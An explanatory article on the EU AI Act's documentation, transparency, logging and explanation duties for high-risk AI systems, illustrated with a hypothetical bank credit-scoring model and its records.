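# Explainability requirements for high-risk AI under the EU AI Act: records, feature traceability and the limits of post-hoc explanation

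## High-risk systems and the people who must be able to understand them

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages up to August 2028. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places few or no duties on most AI software. "High-risk" systems fall between these two groups and include software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or scores loan applicants.

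*AI Act*, the European Commission's overview for the public, gives one reason for regulating high-risk systems. People often cannot find out why an AI system made a prediction, so they cannot easily judge whether it put someone at an unfair disadvantage. The Act therefore requires the organisation that builds a high-risk system to document it and to give the organisation that uses it enough information to understand its outputs. People affected by certain decisions can also demand an explanation. Each of these duties has a different reader, and a document that satisfies one reader can be useless to another, yet compliance teams tend to group the duties under "explainability" and look for one tool to cover them all.

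### Two routes into the high-risk class

The first route to high-risk status is Annex III of the Act, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Classification depends on the system's intended use, whatever technique it runs on. Under essential services, the annex covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or set their credit score, except those used to detect fraud. This entry does not cover models that score only companies.

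The European Commission's *Article 6*, an online text of the provision, exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The exemption covers four cases: the system does a narrow procedural task, improves work that a human has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or only does preparatory work for an assessment. A provider who relies on the exemption must write down its reasoning before the system goes on the market, register the system, and give the reasoning to an authority on request. The exemption doesn't apply to a system that profiles people, meaning that it evaluates personal aspects such as someone's economic situation by automated processing of their data. Scoring an individual's credit is hard to describe as anything other than profiling, so a bank will rarely be able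 to use the exemption for it.

The Act required the European Commission to issue guidelines with practical examples for borderline cases by 2 February 2026. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May, more than three months late and still a draft.

The second route covers products. The AI system must be a product under one of the product-safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, a check by an outside body that it meets the legal requirements. The Commission gives software in robot-assisted surgery as an example. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed what counts as a safety component. Software that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience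 no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The same amendment moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, where almost none of the Act's own duties apply directly. The Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives an AI safety component in a machine as an example of a high-risk system, and that classification is still correct. For products that remain in Section A, the Commission can also limit individual requirements, including those on documentation and transparency, where the sector's own law already protects people at least as well. A manufacturer therefore has to read two bodies of law to know what it must record. A bank's task under this Act is simpler because the Act's duties apply directly to the systems listed in Annex III.

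### Who builds, who uses, who bears the result

Article 3 defines two of the roles, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the article with the 2026 changes marked. A **provider** develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges money. A **deployer**, such as a bank, employer or hospital, uses a system under its own authority in a professional capacity. Companies outside the EU also hold these roles if the system's output is used in the EU.

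The Act uses the term **affected person** in its rules on scope but does not define it. Under Article 86, the term effectively means someone about whom a deployer makes a decision based on a system's output. This person usually has no contract with the provider and may never learn who the provider is.

One organisation can be both provider and deployer. "Putting into service" includes supply for one's own use, so a bank that builds its own scoring model has both sets of duties. A bank that buys the model from a software company is normally only the deployer. Under Article 25 it becomes the provider if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or uses a system that was not high-risk for a high-risk purpose. The bank then needs knowledge that the original provider holds. Since the 2026 amendment, the original provider must hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose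 known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

### A loan refused on 14 February 2028

A hypothetical bank scores loan applicants with version 4.2 of a model that uses two yes/no inputs. The bank refuses a loan when the predicted risk of default is 10% or more.

| Debt payments above 35% of income | Missed payment in the past 12 months | Predicted default risk | Decision |
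|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 4% | Lend |
| Yes | No | 6% | Lend |
| No | Yes | 8% | Lend |
| Yes | Yes | 14% | Refuse |

On 14 February 2028, someone who earns €2,400 a month and pays €900 of it on existing debts applies for a loan. The debt payments are 37.5% of income, so the first value is yes. The applicant missed a payment on 1 March 2027, 350 days earlier, so the second value is also yes. The model gives 14% and the bank refuses the loan. The bank would have approved it if only one of the two values, either one, had been yes.

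A regulator might doubt that a table with four rows is an AI system, because Article 3 requires an AI system to infer from its input how to generate its output. This example therefore assumes that the percentages were learned from the bank's past loans, and that the table is the smallest in a family of systems, the rest of which are far too big to print.

Each of the two values is a **feature**, an input to a model. Neither appeared in that form on the application. The bank calculated one from two sums of money and the other from two dates. If an error in either calculation had produced a wrong "yes", the model would have had no way to distinguish it from a correct one.

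A **model version** is one fixed state of a model, here the four percentages and the code that looks them up. If the bank re-estimated the percentages on newer loans and 14% became 13%, that would be another version, even with the same two features. The 10% cut-off is the bank's lending rule, not part of the model. With a cut-off of 15%, the bank would have approved the loan using the same version 4.2, so a full account of the refusal has to include the cut-off as well as the model.

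Anyone can read this table without help, but models in commercial use can combine hundreds of features in ways that no one can follow by eye, so their owners turn to a **post-hoc explanation**, an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. SHAP, the best-known family of such methods, uses a rule from game theory to assign each feature a share of the output. Because the explanation is a separate calculation, it can mislead even when the model has run exactly as its builders intended.

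An **audit-grade explanation**, a term that does not come from the Act, meets a stricter standard. An outsider can reproduce it from retained records, it is faithful to the model version used (it correctly describes what that version does), and it states its limits. For the refused applicant, it could say that version 4.2 received two yes answers and returned a risk of 14%, that the cut-off was 10%, and that either yes alone would have left the risk below the cut-off. An inspector who has the income, the debt payments, the two dates, the cut-off and version 4.2 can redo every step. The explanation should also state that it covers how the bank arrived at the refusal, but not whether 14% was a good estimate for this applicant, which depends on how well the model predicts.

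### Three duties with three different readers

Article 11 requires the provider to prepare technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into service. The documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements and give authorities and notified bodies (the outside assessors designated under the Act) the information they need to check this. Annex IV sets its minimum contents, which describe the system as a whole. In the example, the file would cover which past loans the percentages came from, how the developers estimated them, and how well they predicted defaults, but not the refused applicant's case. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones currently go to a notified body. The provider of a credit model therefore assesses its own compliance, and the first outsider to read the file may be a supervisor following up a complaint after the system is in use.

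Article 13 requires the provider to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions for use. A loan officer who sees "14%" has to know that the figure is a probability of default, what period it covers, how often such predictions are wrong, and for which kinds of applicant the model performs worse. This general information is meant for a professional who will read hundreds of outputs. Even when it is complete and correct, it may not give the reason for any particular refusal.

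Only Article 86 reaches the single case, and here the deployer owes the duty. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, an affected person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of two things: the part the AI system played in the decision-making procedure, and the main elements of the decision. Several conditions apply:

- The deployer took the decision on the basis of output from an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure.
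- The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- Other EU law does not already give them the same right.

Article 86 does not cover systems that are high-risk only through Annex I, so a patient cannot use it to ask about the software in a surgical robot. The bank's applicant probably can use it, and the answer has to explain the procedure as well as the score, including whether the 14% decided the application or an employee reviewed it. A chart of feature shares does not show which of these happened.

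These duties depend on each other in an awkward way. Article 86 binds the deployer, but if the deployer bought the model, the provider has most of the knowledge needed for an answer. If the provider's instructions describe 14% only as "elevated risk", even a willing bank has very little to build an explanation from. None of the three articles names a method of explanation. The 2026 amendment changed the timetable but left Articles 13 and 86 as they were. In Article 11, it mainly extended the simplified documentation already available to small companies to somewhat larger ones.

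### When the duties apply

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package on digital law (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. The Omnibus was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original high-risk rules would have begun to apply. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal set of amendments to the Act.

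The legislators said the delay was mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and another in August 2025. One standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. A provider that starts work now therefore has to plan its documentation largely from the text of the Act.

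| Who or what | Date in the amended Act | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

The first two rows come from Article 113 and cover Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 11 and 13. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the postponement does not mention.

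The third row covers Article 111, which deals with systems already in use. If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the relevant date, only the Act's prohibitions apply to it unless its design changes significantly from that date on. The European Parliament and Council explain in a recital that once a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the deadline, it can keep selling others afterwards without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. Because the cut-off moved with the application date, credit models launched in the sixteen months after August 2026 now qualify for this exemption too. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

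Recital 177 of the original Act treats a "significant" change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines that as a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Older models have often had no such assessment, so there may be no list of foreseen changes to compare a retraining with. A bank that wants to rely on the exemption should at least be able to show what its model looked like on 2 December 2027.

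The invented bank could have relied on it if version 4.2 had gone live in November 2027 and stayed unchanged. The high-risk duties would then not have covered the refusal of 14 February 2028. The example assumes instead that version 4.2 was a new design and that the bank put it into service after 2 December 2027.

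## Writing the technical documentation: models, data and versions

The invented bank built version 4.2 itself, so it is both provider and deployer, and it had to write the technical documentation before the model scored its first applicant. The European Commission's text of *Article 11*, as consolidated in July 2026, also requires providers to keep this documentation up to date. The Commission's online text of *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents in nine points. Some of these contents, such as photographs of a product's exterior, have no bearing on explanation, but others are needed to work out later why version 4.2 returned 14%.

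Annex IV mostly lists the topics that the documentation must cover, without specifying what evidence is sufficient. A provider could write "We cleaned the training data and checked their quality" under the heading for data, but an inspector could not verify that from the entry. A good entry includes enough detail for a qualified person who did not work on the system to find a mistake.

### Versions and changes

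Point 1 requires the system's purpose, the provider's name and the version "reflecting its relation to previous versions". Point 6 adds a description of relevant changes over the system's life. A version number alone is weak evidence, because anyone can put the label 4.2 on the wrong model. A fingerprint is better. This is a short code calculated from the model file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. An inspector can recalculate it and confirm that the stored model is the documented one. Each change also needs a date, a reason, a name and the test results from before and after. The bank's entry might read:

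> Version 4.2 of the credit risk model is in service from 10 January 2028. It estimates the risk that an individual applicant will default within 24 months of receiving a loan. It replaces version 4.1, which also used the applicant's time at their current address. We removed that input because it added almost nothing to accuracy and counted against people who had recently moved. The release record holds the fingerprint of the model file and both sets of test results. The head of credit risk approved the change on 20 December 2027.

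Changes that the provider plans in advance go under point 2(f). They are worth documenting carefully because they then do not count as substantial modifications and need no new conformity assessment. The bank could record that it will re-estimate the four percentages every January by the same method, and will release the result only if no percentage has moved by more than two percentage points. A drop from 14% to 13% would then be a new version covered by the existing plan.

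### Logic, architecture and "the relevance of the different parameters"

Point 2(b) comes closest to requiring an explanation of how the model works. It covers the general logic, the key design choices and the assumptions behind them, the main classification choices, what the system optimises for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". The Act does not define "parameters". To an engineer, a parameter is usually a number that training produces. Other readers will take the word to mean the inputs, or the settings that developers choose. No one can describe the relevance of each learned number in a model that has millions, so the workable reading for large models is inputs and settings, and a cautious provider documents both.

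Even with two inputs, relevance does not reduce to one figure each. A missed payment adds 4 percentage points to the predicted risk of someone with low debt payments and 8 points to that of someone with high ones. A file that ranked the missed payment first and the debt payments second would have the order right. It would also hide the fact that only the combination crosses the bank's cut-off. A fuller entry:

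> The model uses only the applicant's two answers and looks up the default rate among past borrowers with the same answers. High debt payments add 2 percentage points to the score if the applicant has no missed payment and 6 if they have one. A missed payment adds 4 points without high debt payments and 8 with them. We chose yes/no inputs over exact amounts so that loan officers could check a score by hand, and we accepted some loss of accuracy. The bank refuses applicants who score 10% or above, but that rule is outside the model and has its own change record.

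The sentence about accuracy needs support from the rejected design's results on the same test loans. The cut-off belongs in the entry because "main classification choices" arguably includes it. If the bank had bought the model, the seller's file could not contain the cut-off, and the bank would need to record it itself.

Point 2(c) requires the description of the architecture to explain how software components "build on or feed into each other". In this example, a useful diagram starts at the application form and the payment records, passes through the code that calculates the two features, and ends at the lending rule. Many diagrams start at a box labelled "model input", which here would leave out the two calculations where a mistake is most likely.

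### Data, inputs and tests

Point 2(d) calls for datasheets on the training data, covering where the data came from, how the provider obtained and selected them, and how it labelled and cleaned them. Point 3 adds "specifications on input data, as appropriate". Here is a combined entry for both:

> We used 10,000 loans that the bank granted to individuals in 2023 and 2024, extracted from the loan ledger on 15 July 2027. A loan counts as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within 24 months. We left out loans with no recorded income. People the bank refused in those years are absent because they have no repayment history with us. The "debt payments" feature is "yes" if monthly payments on existing debts exceed 35% of monthly income. The "missed payment" feature is "yes" if the applicant missed any payment in the 12 months before the decision.

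| Debt payments above 35% of income | Missed payment in the past 12 months | Loans | Defaults | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 6,000 | 240 | 4% |
| Yes | No | 2,000 | 120 | 6% |
| No | Yes | 1,500 | 120 | 8% |
| Yes | Yes | 500 | 70 | 14% |

With these counts, a reader can recalculate the 14% as 70 divided by 500 and see that it comes from the smallest group. The 95% confidence interval for a sample of 500 is about 11% to 17%, which is entirely above the cut-off. Seven defaults among 50 loans would also make 14%, but the interval would run from below 10% to above 20%, and the bank would have a much weaker case for refusing anyone based on that rate.

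The words "before the decision" also matter because they set the date from which the twelve months are counted back. Suppose someone with the same history as the applicant, including the missed payment on 1 March 2027, applies in mid-February 2028 and gets a decision three weeks later. If the twelve months are counted back from the application, they include the missed payment, so the value is "yes" and the bank refuses the loan. If they are counted back from the decision, the value is "no", the predicted risk is 6% and the bank lends. A specification that reads only "missed payment, past 12 months" leaves this choice to whoever writes the code.

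Under point 2(g) the provider describes its testing, including for potentially discriminatory effects, and files "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". A supervisor can then question the people who signed. Each report should also carry the fingerprint of the model tested and identify the test loans, which must not be among the 10,000 used to set the percentages.

When a bias test uses sensitive data, the signed report has to contain the full results for each group, because nobody will be able to repeat the test once the provider deletes the data. The European Parliament and Council moved the rules on sensitive data into a new Article 4a in 2026. A provider may use data on ethnicity or health, for example, to detect and correct bias if no other data would work. It must delete those data once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends, whichever comes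 first.

The file must also include the instructions for use and describe the technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs. A screenshot of the loan officer's screen shows only that a measure exists. A trial in which loan officers read sample scores and the provider recorded how many they misread would be better evidence that it helps.

### What Annex IV leaves out

Annex IV doesn't name an explanation method. A provider can complete all nine points without using SHAP, and running SHAP alone wouldn't satisfy any of them. The annex doesn't require an interpretable model and has no heading for individual decisions. Nor does it expressly require **feature lineage**, the recorded path from source data through each transformation to the value the model received; the word "features" appears only once, referring to the outside of a product.

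It also does not expressly require the provider to store the trained model or the training data alongside the description. Even a thorough description is not enough to run the version it describes.

Other duties require much of this anyway. Article 10 requires data governance for the training, validation and testing data, including their origin and preparation operations such as labelling, cleaning, enrichment and aggregation. Dividing €900 by €2,400 and comparing the result with 35% is one such operation. The article also requires the provider to set out its assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", which is hard to do without considering each feature separately. A missed payment, for example, might indicate a lack of money or a direct debit that the applicant's previous bank set up wrongly. The provider must also look for biases and gaps in the data, and a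 bias often originates in one badly defined column.

Article 10 governs the data used to develop the model, not the values it receives in operation. A provider could therefore trace all 10,000 past loans to their sources and still have no such trail for the applicant of 14 February 2028. For live cases, the reasons to keep one are the input specifications in point 3, the logging duty in Article 12 and the applicant's right to an explanation. None of these explicitly requires lineage, but a bank that cannot show where an input value such as "yes" came from will struggle to defend it.

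### Who opens the file, and when

Like most Annex III providers, the provider of a credit model assesses its own compliance under Article 43, using the "internal control" procedure in Annex VI. It checks its quality management system, examines the technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that the development process matches the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. No outside body checks the documentation before launch, so the provider can go years without noticing errors in it.

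A provider of a biometric system may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or the common specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place. As long as neither covers the requirements, the provider needs a notified body. That body gets full access to the data sets and, if other means of checking have failed, to the trained model and its parameters. AI in products under Section A of Annex I follows the product's own assessment procedure. Since the 2026 amendment, that procedure must include the provider's quality management system. Notified bodies that already work under those product laws can carry out the AI checks if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

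After launch, Article 74 gives the market surveillance authority full access to the technical documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, through a remote connection where appropriate. For a bank's credit model, this authority is normally the national financial supervisor. It can get the source code only if it gives reasons, the code is necessary for judging conformity, and testing based on the data and documentation has been exhausted or proved insufficient. Sparse documentation therefore makes a request for the code more likely.

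Under the amended Article 77, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights now get documents through the market surveillance authority. That authority must give them the documents they need without undue delay, requesting these from the provider or deployer if necessary. A refused applicant has no right to the file under any of these provisions.

Article 18 sets the retention period at ten years from the day the system goes on the market or into service. For version 4.2, that means until 10 January 2038. Banks keep the file as part of the records that financial services law already requires of them. If the bank were still using version 4.2 in December 2037, someone refused that month could complain after the Act's retention duty had expired. A provider that wants to be able to answer for its decisions should therefore count the ten years from the last decision.

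### Information from suppliers

Few providers make every part of a system themselves. If a credit bureau calculated the missed-payment value and sent the bank only a yes or a no, the bank would have to document a feature that another company defined. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the two that specifies the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendment added AI models to the list of supplied items. It also made breaches of this duty, and of the original provider's duty to help a new one, punishable under Article 99. For large firms, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

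The Act leaves the terms to the parties. For this feature, the bank would want the exact rule for the twelve months, notice before the bureau changes that rule, and access to the underlying payment record if an applicant disputes it. It would also want the bureau to keep its records for as long as the bank keeps its own.

The duty does not bind people who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. Much of the software for training and explaining models is open source, including the best-known SHAP library. A provider that uses such software cannot rely on the publisher for information, so it has to record which release it used and check for itself how that release behaves.

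### Standards, guidelines and the simplified form in late 2026

Harmonised standards are supposed to define for providers what is good enough. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which the Commission has requested such standards, including data sets, logging, transparency, quality management and conformity assessment. Technical documentation is not among them, so no forthcoming standard would set a layout for the Annex IV file, though standards in several of the ten areas would supply parts of its contents.

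A published standard gains legal effect only after the Commission reviews it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider who follows it then has a presumption of conformity, so an authority has to prove non-compliance. By December 2026, only the quality management standard, EN 18286, had been cited. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, already listed it as published in July. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced the citation on 19 October.

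The same data sheet listed the standards that matter most for this file as still under development: prEN 18284 on data sets, the three parts of prEN 18229 on logging, transparency and human oversight, and prEN 18285 on conformity assessment. Of those with a visible date, the logging part was furthest along. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, sent out their *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) for comment in May. They have also shortened the procedure. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft with a positive result in the comment round can skip the final vote, and the drafting committee will deal with the comments in the next version. A provider who builds its records around a first edition can therefore expect a second one fairly soon.

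On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). A certificate under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 is not a substitute for the quality management system that the Act requires because, as the European Commission points out, the standard's goals and definitions differ from that system's.

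The lack of harmonised standards makes the technical documentation longer. Point 7 of Annex IV requires a provider to list the harmonised standards it has applied or, if it has applied none, to describe in detail how it met the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, which include those on data, logging and transparency. Read literally, point 7 lets a provider that has applied only the quality management standard skip this description. Skipping it would be risky, because quality management belongs to Section 3 and the file would not show the authority how the provider met Section 2.

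Official guidance is also incomplete. Article 96 obliges the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, but sets no date for them. Guidelines on combining the Act with product law are due by 1 August 2027. Guidance on monitoring after launch is due by 2 September 2027, with a voluntary template that would help with point 9 of Annex IV. The draft guidelines of May 2026 help a company decide whether it needs a file, but do not explain what to put in it.

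The simplified documentation for smaller firms now also covers small mid-caps, broadly companies with fewer than 750 staff that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business. Firms that take this option must use the Commission's form rather than their own short version, and Article 11 sets no deadline for the Commission to produce that form. The form changes how a firm presents each required element but doesn't remove any, so a five-person company with a credit model still has to know where its data came from.

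### Model cards, datasheets and templates

Developers already have formats for describing their work. A **model card** is a short standard description of a model's purpose, its performance for different groups, and its known limits. A **datasheet** describes a data set, including why its makers collected it and how they cleaned it. Annex IV uses the word "datasheets" but does not mention model cards. Developers can also use templates based on the annex's headings. Of all these formats, only the Commission's form for smaller firms has legal status.

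| Format | What it covers well | What the provider must add |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Purpose, performance by group, limits | Version history, architecture, signed test reports |
| Datasheet | Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of training data | Rules for calculating live inputs |
| Template based on Annex IV | Every heading in the annex | The evidence under each heading |

The three formats work well together, with the template as the main document and the other two as attachments. The template is the riskiest of the three because a filled box looks finished regardless of its content. A provider can reduce this risk by linking every entry to a stored item, such as a test report, data extract or code release, and having someone other than the writer open that item.

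*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) sorts the Act's duties for high-risk systems into 11 requirements, splits these into 48 smaller ones and matches them with 66 checks intended to provide evidence. Each check is either a control, which looks at documents and procedures, or a test, which measures how the system behaves. Each applies to the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product.

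The main benefit for someone compiling a file is that version control, model and data lineage, and retention are each checked separately, so they can see which records are missing. In the worked case, an intrusion detector for vehicles at the Swedish truck maker Scania, lineage would run from raw captures of network traffic through the processing scripts and training data to the trained model and the version deployed in the vehicle.

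The mapping is less useful for checking whether those records are accurate. Eight of the nine checks under technical documentation and record-keeping are controls, and the only test concerns performance. A provider could pass the checks on version control and lineage without anyone running the stored model or recalculating any features.

The mapping also differs from the text of the Act in places. Buscemi and colleagues state that they derived some items from the Act themselves, and lineage is best read as one of these. Their explainability check tests for "recognised local explanation techniques", such as feature attribution, but its source is an audit manual from ISACA, an association of IT auditors, not Article 13. They also place log retention under Article 18, although Article 19 covers it and sets a different period.

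The Scania case also has limits. Many of its entries are instructions, such as providing a datasheet, so it is partly a plan for a file still to be written. Motor vehicles also fall under Section B of Annex I, where the Act's duties mostly do not apply directly. The list is still a good basis for an internal review if the reviewer adds tests.

### Complete files that describe the wrong system

Suppose the bank launched version 4.2 on 10 January 2028 but left the file for version 4.1 in place. The file looks complete, with an entry under every heading and a signature on every test report. When the refused applicant complains, an employee opens the file, reads that the model considers time at the current address, and replies that a recent move counted against the application. This is false, because version 4.2 does not use that input. The applicant might then wait two years before trying again,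 when paying off some debt would have helped.

The bank can prevent this by setting its release software to block any model whose fingerprint does not appear in an approved file. Overwriting old entries causes a similar problem later. Article 11 requires the file to be kept up to date, and a team that takes this literally may replace the entries for version 4.2 when the next version arrives. The file would still outline the changes under point 6, but it would no longer contain the description that applied on 14 February 2028. The bank can easily avoid this by keeping dated, read-only copies.

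Test reports can stop matching the deployed model in the same way. If the bank tests a candidate model in November, adjusts one percentage in December and launches in January, the signed report covers a version that the bank never used on applicants. The bank can catch the mismatch in a few seconds by comparing the fingerprint in the report with the one in the release record.

However, a fingerprint of the model file does not cover the code that calculates the features. Suppose an engineer decides that rent should count as a debt payment and edits the code that calculates the ratio. The four percentages stay the same, and so do the fingerprint and the version number. But for someone with a monthly income of €2,400 who pays €300 on a loan and €700 in rent, the ratio rises from 12.5% to almost 42%, and the first answer changes from "no" to "yes". If that person has a missed payment on record,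 their predicted risk rises from 8% to 14% and the bank refuses the loan. The feature code therefore needs its own version number and fingerprint, and the bank has to record which release of that code produced each applicant's values.

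## Logging decisions and tracing each input to its source

To explain the refusal of 14 February 2028, the bank needs both the technical documentation and the **log**, the automatic record of events while the system runs. If the log omits the inputs the model received that day, the bank may be unable to reconstruct them later, even with perfect documentation and an unchanged copy of the model.

### What Article 12 requires

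The European Commission's *Article 12*, an online text of the provision, starts with a design requirement: a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. A spreadsheet in which an employee types up each refusal would not meet it, however careful the notes. The logs must provide a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system" and capture events relevant to three purposes:

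- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification
- the provider's monitoring of the system after launch, under Article 72
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation, under Article 26(5)

Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article has no such list for credit scoring, recruitment or exam marking. A bank could log "model called at 10:04, no error" for every applicant and claim that its system records events automatically, even though the entries wouldn't show who had been refused.

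Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, asks what a provider would have to record to establish later which part of a system caused an outcome. The paper is mainly about AI agents, but its reading of Article 12 applies to any high-risk system. Mahale finds that all three purposes concern the system as a whole. The monitoring duty in Article 72, for example, covers interaction with other AI systems but not interaction between the components of one system. A provider could therefore log enough for these purposes and still not know which component caused the outcome in a disputed case. In the bank's system, the components are the two feature calculations, the table of percentages and the lending rule. A log of scores alone would show that refusals had doubled in a month, but not whether the applicants had changed or an engineer had started counting rent as debt.

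Mahale is right about the wording, but the three purposes may require more than that reading suggests. Discrimination is a risk to fundamental rights, and a provider can hardly detect it from scores without the inputs that produced them. A credit model's intended purpose is to assess individuals, so "appropriate" traceability arguably means being able to trace an individual assessment. A supervisor could use both arguments to demand inputs, outputs and versions for each decision. Nobody has tested these arguments yet, because Article 12 does not apply to credit models until 2 December 2027.

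The Act leaves the details of logging to European standards, but the Commission's standardisation request of June 2025 refers the standards bodies back to the Act. Mahale found that the request's whole specification for logging is 32 words long and instructs those bodies to cover all the elements of Article 12.

Under Article 21, a provider must give a competent authority access to a system's logs on a reasoned request, to the extent that the provider controls them. How useful this access is depends on which fields the provider chose to log, because an authority cannot obtain a value that the system never recorded.

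Mahale also points out that the right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, sixteen months before anyone has to keep the logs that could support an explanation. A deployer might reply that the postponement also covers Article 6, which defines the high-risk class, so the right cannot apply to any system until December 2027. The refusal in the example came after both dates.

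### What the draft standards add

Article 12 of the Act uses the word "traceability" without defining it. In the draft European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, CEN-CENELEC define traceability, for the purposes of Article 12, as the ability to reconstruct from the logs a sufficient account of how the system was functioning. The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can use it to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

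This test is demanding enough that a version number would not pass it without the model's fingerprint. But it is also narrow, because the definition doesn't mention affected persons, so a log could pass without containing the reasons for any refusal.

Under the draft, events can include changes in inputs, performance, security status and data quality. Providers choose what to log by analysing the hazardous situations their system could create, and they must keep reassessing that choice. If a harm would be irreversible, the logs have to last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. It is debatable whether a refused mortgage is irreversible, because the bank can lend to the same person a year later, but someone else may have bought the house by then.

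The European draft builds on an international one, ISO/IEC 24970. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard contains the technical specification. The European standard adapts it to the Act and is the one that can give a presumption of conformity. Smith reported in June 2026 that the international text had reached its final draft, so details may differ from the earlier version described here.

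That earlier version is CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, a draft from 2025. It describes a log entry as a timestamp, an identifier for whatever produced the entry, a code for the type of event, the content and an indicator of severity. The content can include input features and output values. The technical documentation must justify how the provider decided which events were relevant, how accurate the timestamps are, and where storage or privacy limited the logging. It must also specify what happens when the log runs out of memory, which a provider may overlook until heavy use leaves a gap in the record.

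VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the German electrical engineering association's summary of the same draft, lists what logs must capture. Most of the items concern faults: error codes, severity, failed operations, retries and recovery steps. The rest are timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. These fields suit a maintenance engineer, but a log designed around them would contain almost nothing about the refusal of 14 February, which involved no error. aai-institute's *Record keeping*, a guide for engineers, is closer to what an explanation needs because it recommends recording input and output data, timestamps, expected outputs and any changes that users make.

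### Six months, ten years and data protection

Article 19, in the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers. Banks must keep the logs as part of the records required by financial services law, so they also have to check the retention periods in that law.

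Six months is too short a time to keep a credit model's logs. Version 4.2 predicts whether a borrower will default within 24 months, so to check its predictions the bank has to compare the logged scores with what borrowers did over the following two years. If the bank deleted the scores after six months, it could not do the monitoring that the logs are meant to support under the Act.

Legal claims last longer still. In Germany the general limitation period for civil claims is three years, starting at the end of the year in which the claim arose and the claimant learned of it. In France it is five years from the day the claimant knew, or should have known, of the relevant facts. The table assumes that the applicant learned the facts on the day of the refusal.

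| Record or deadline | End date |
|---|---|
| Minimum retention of the log entry | 14 August 2028 |
| Civil claim in Germany | 31 December 2031 |
| Civil claim in France | February 2033 |
| Retention of the technical documentation | 10 January 2038 |

Someone who sued in 2030 could therefore face a bank that still had a full description of its model but no record of the inputs it had received. The missing record would be a problem for the bank too. Under EU rules on discrimination by ethnic origin or sex, once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant has to prove that there was none, and a general description of version 4.2 would not be enough to do that.

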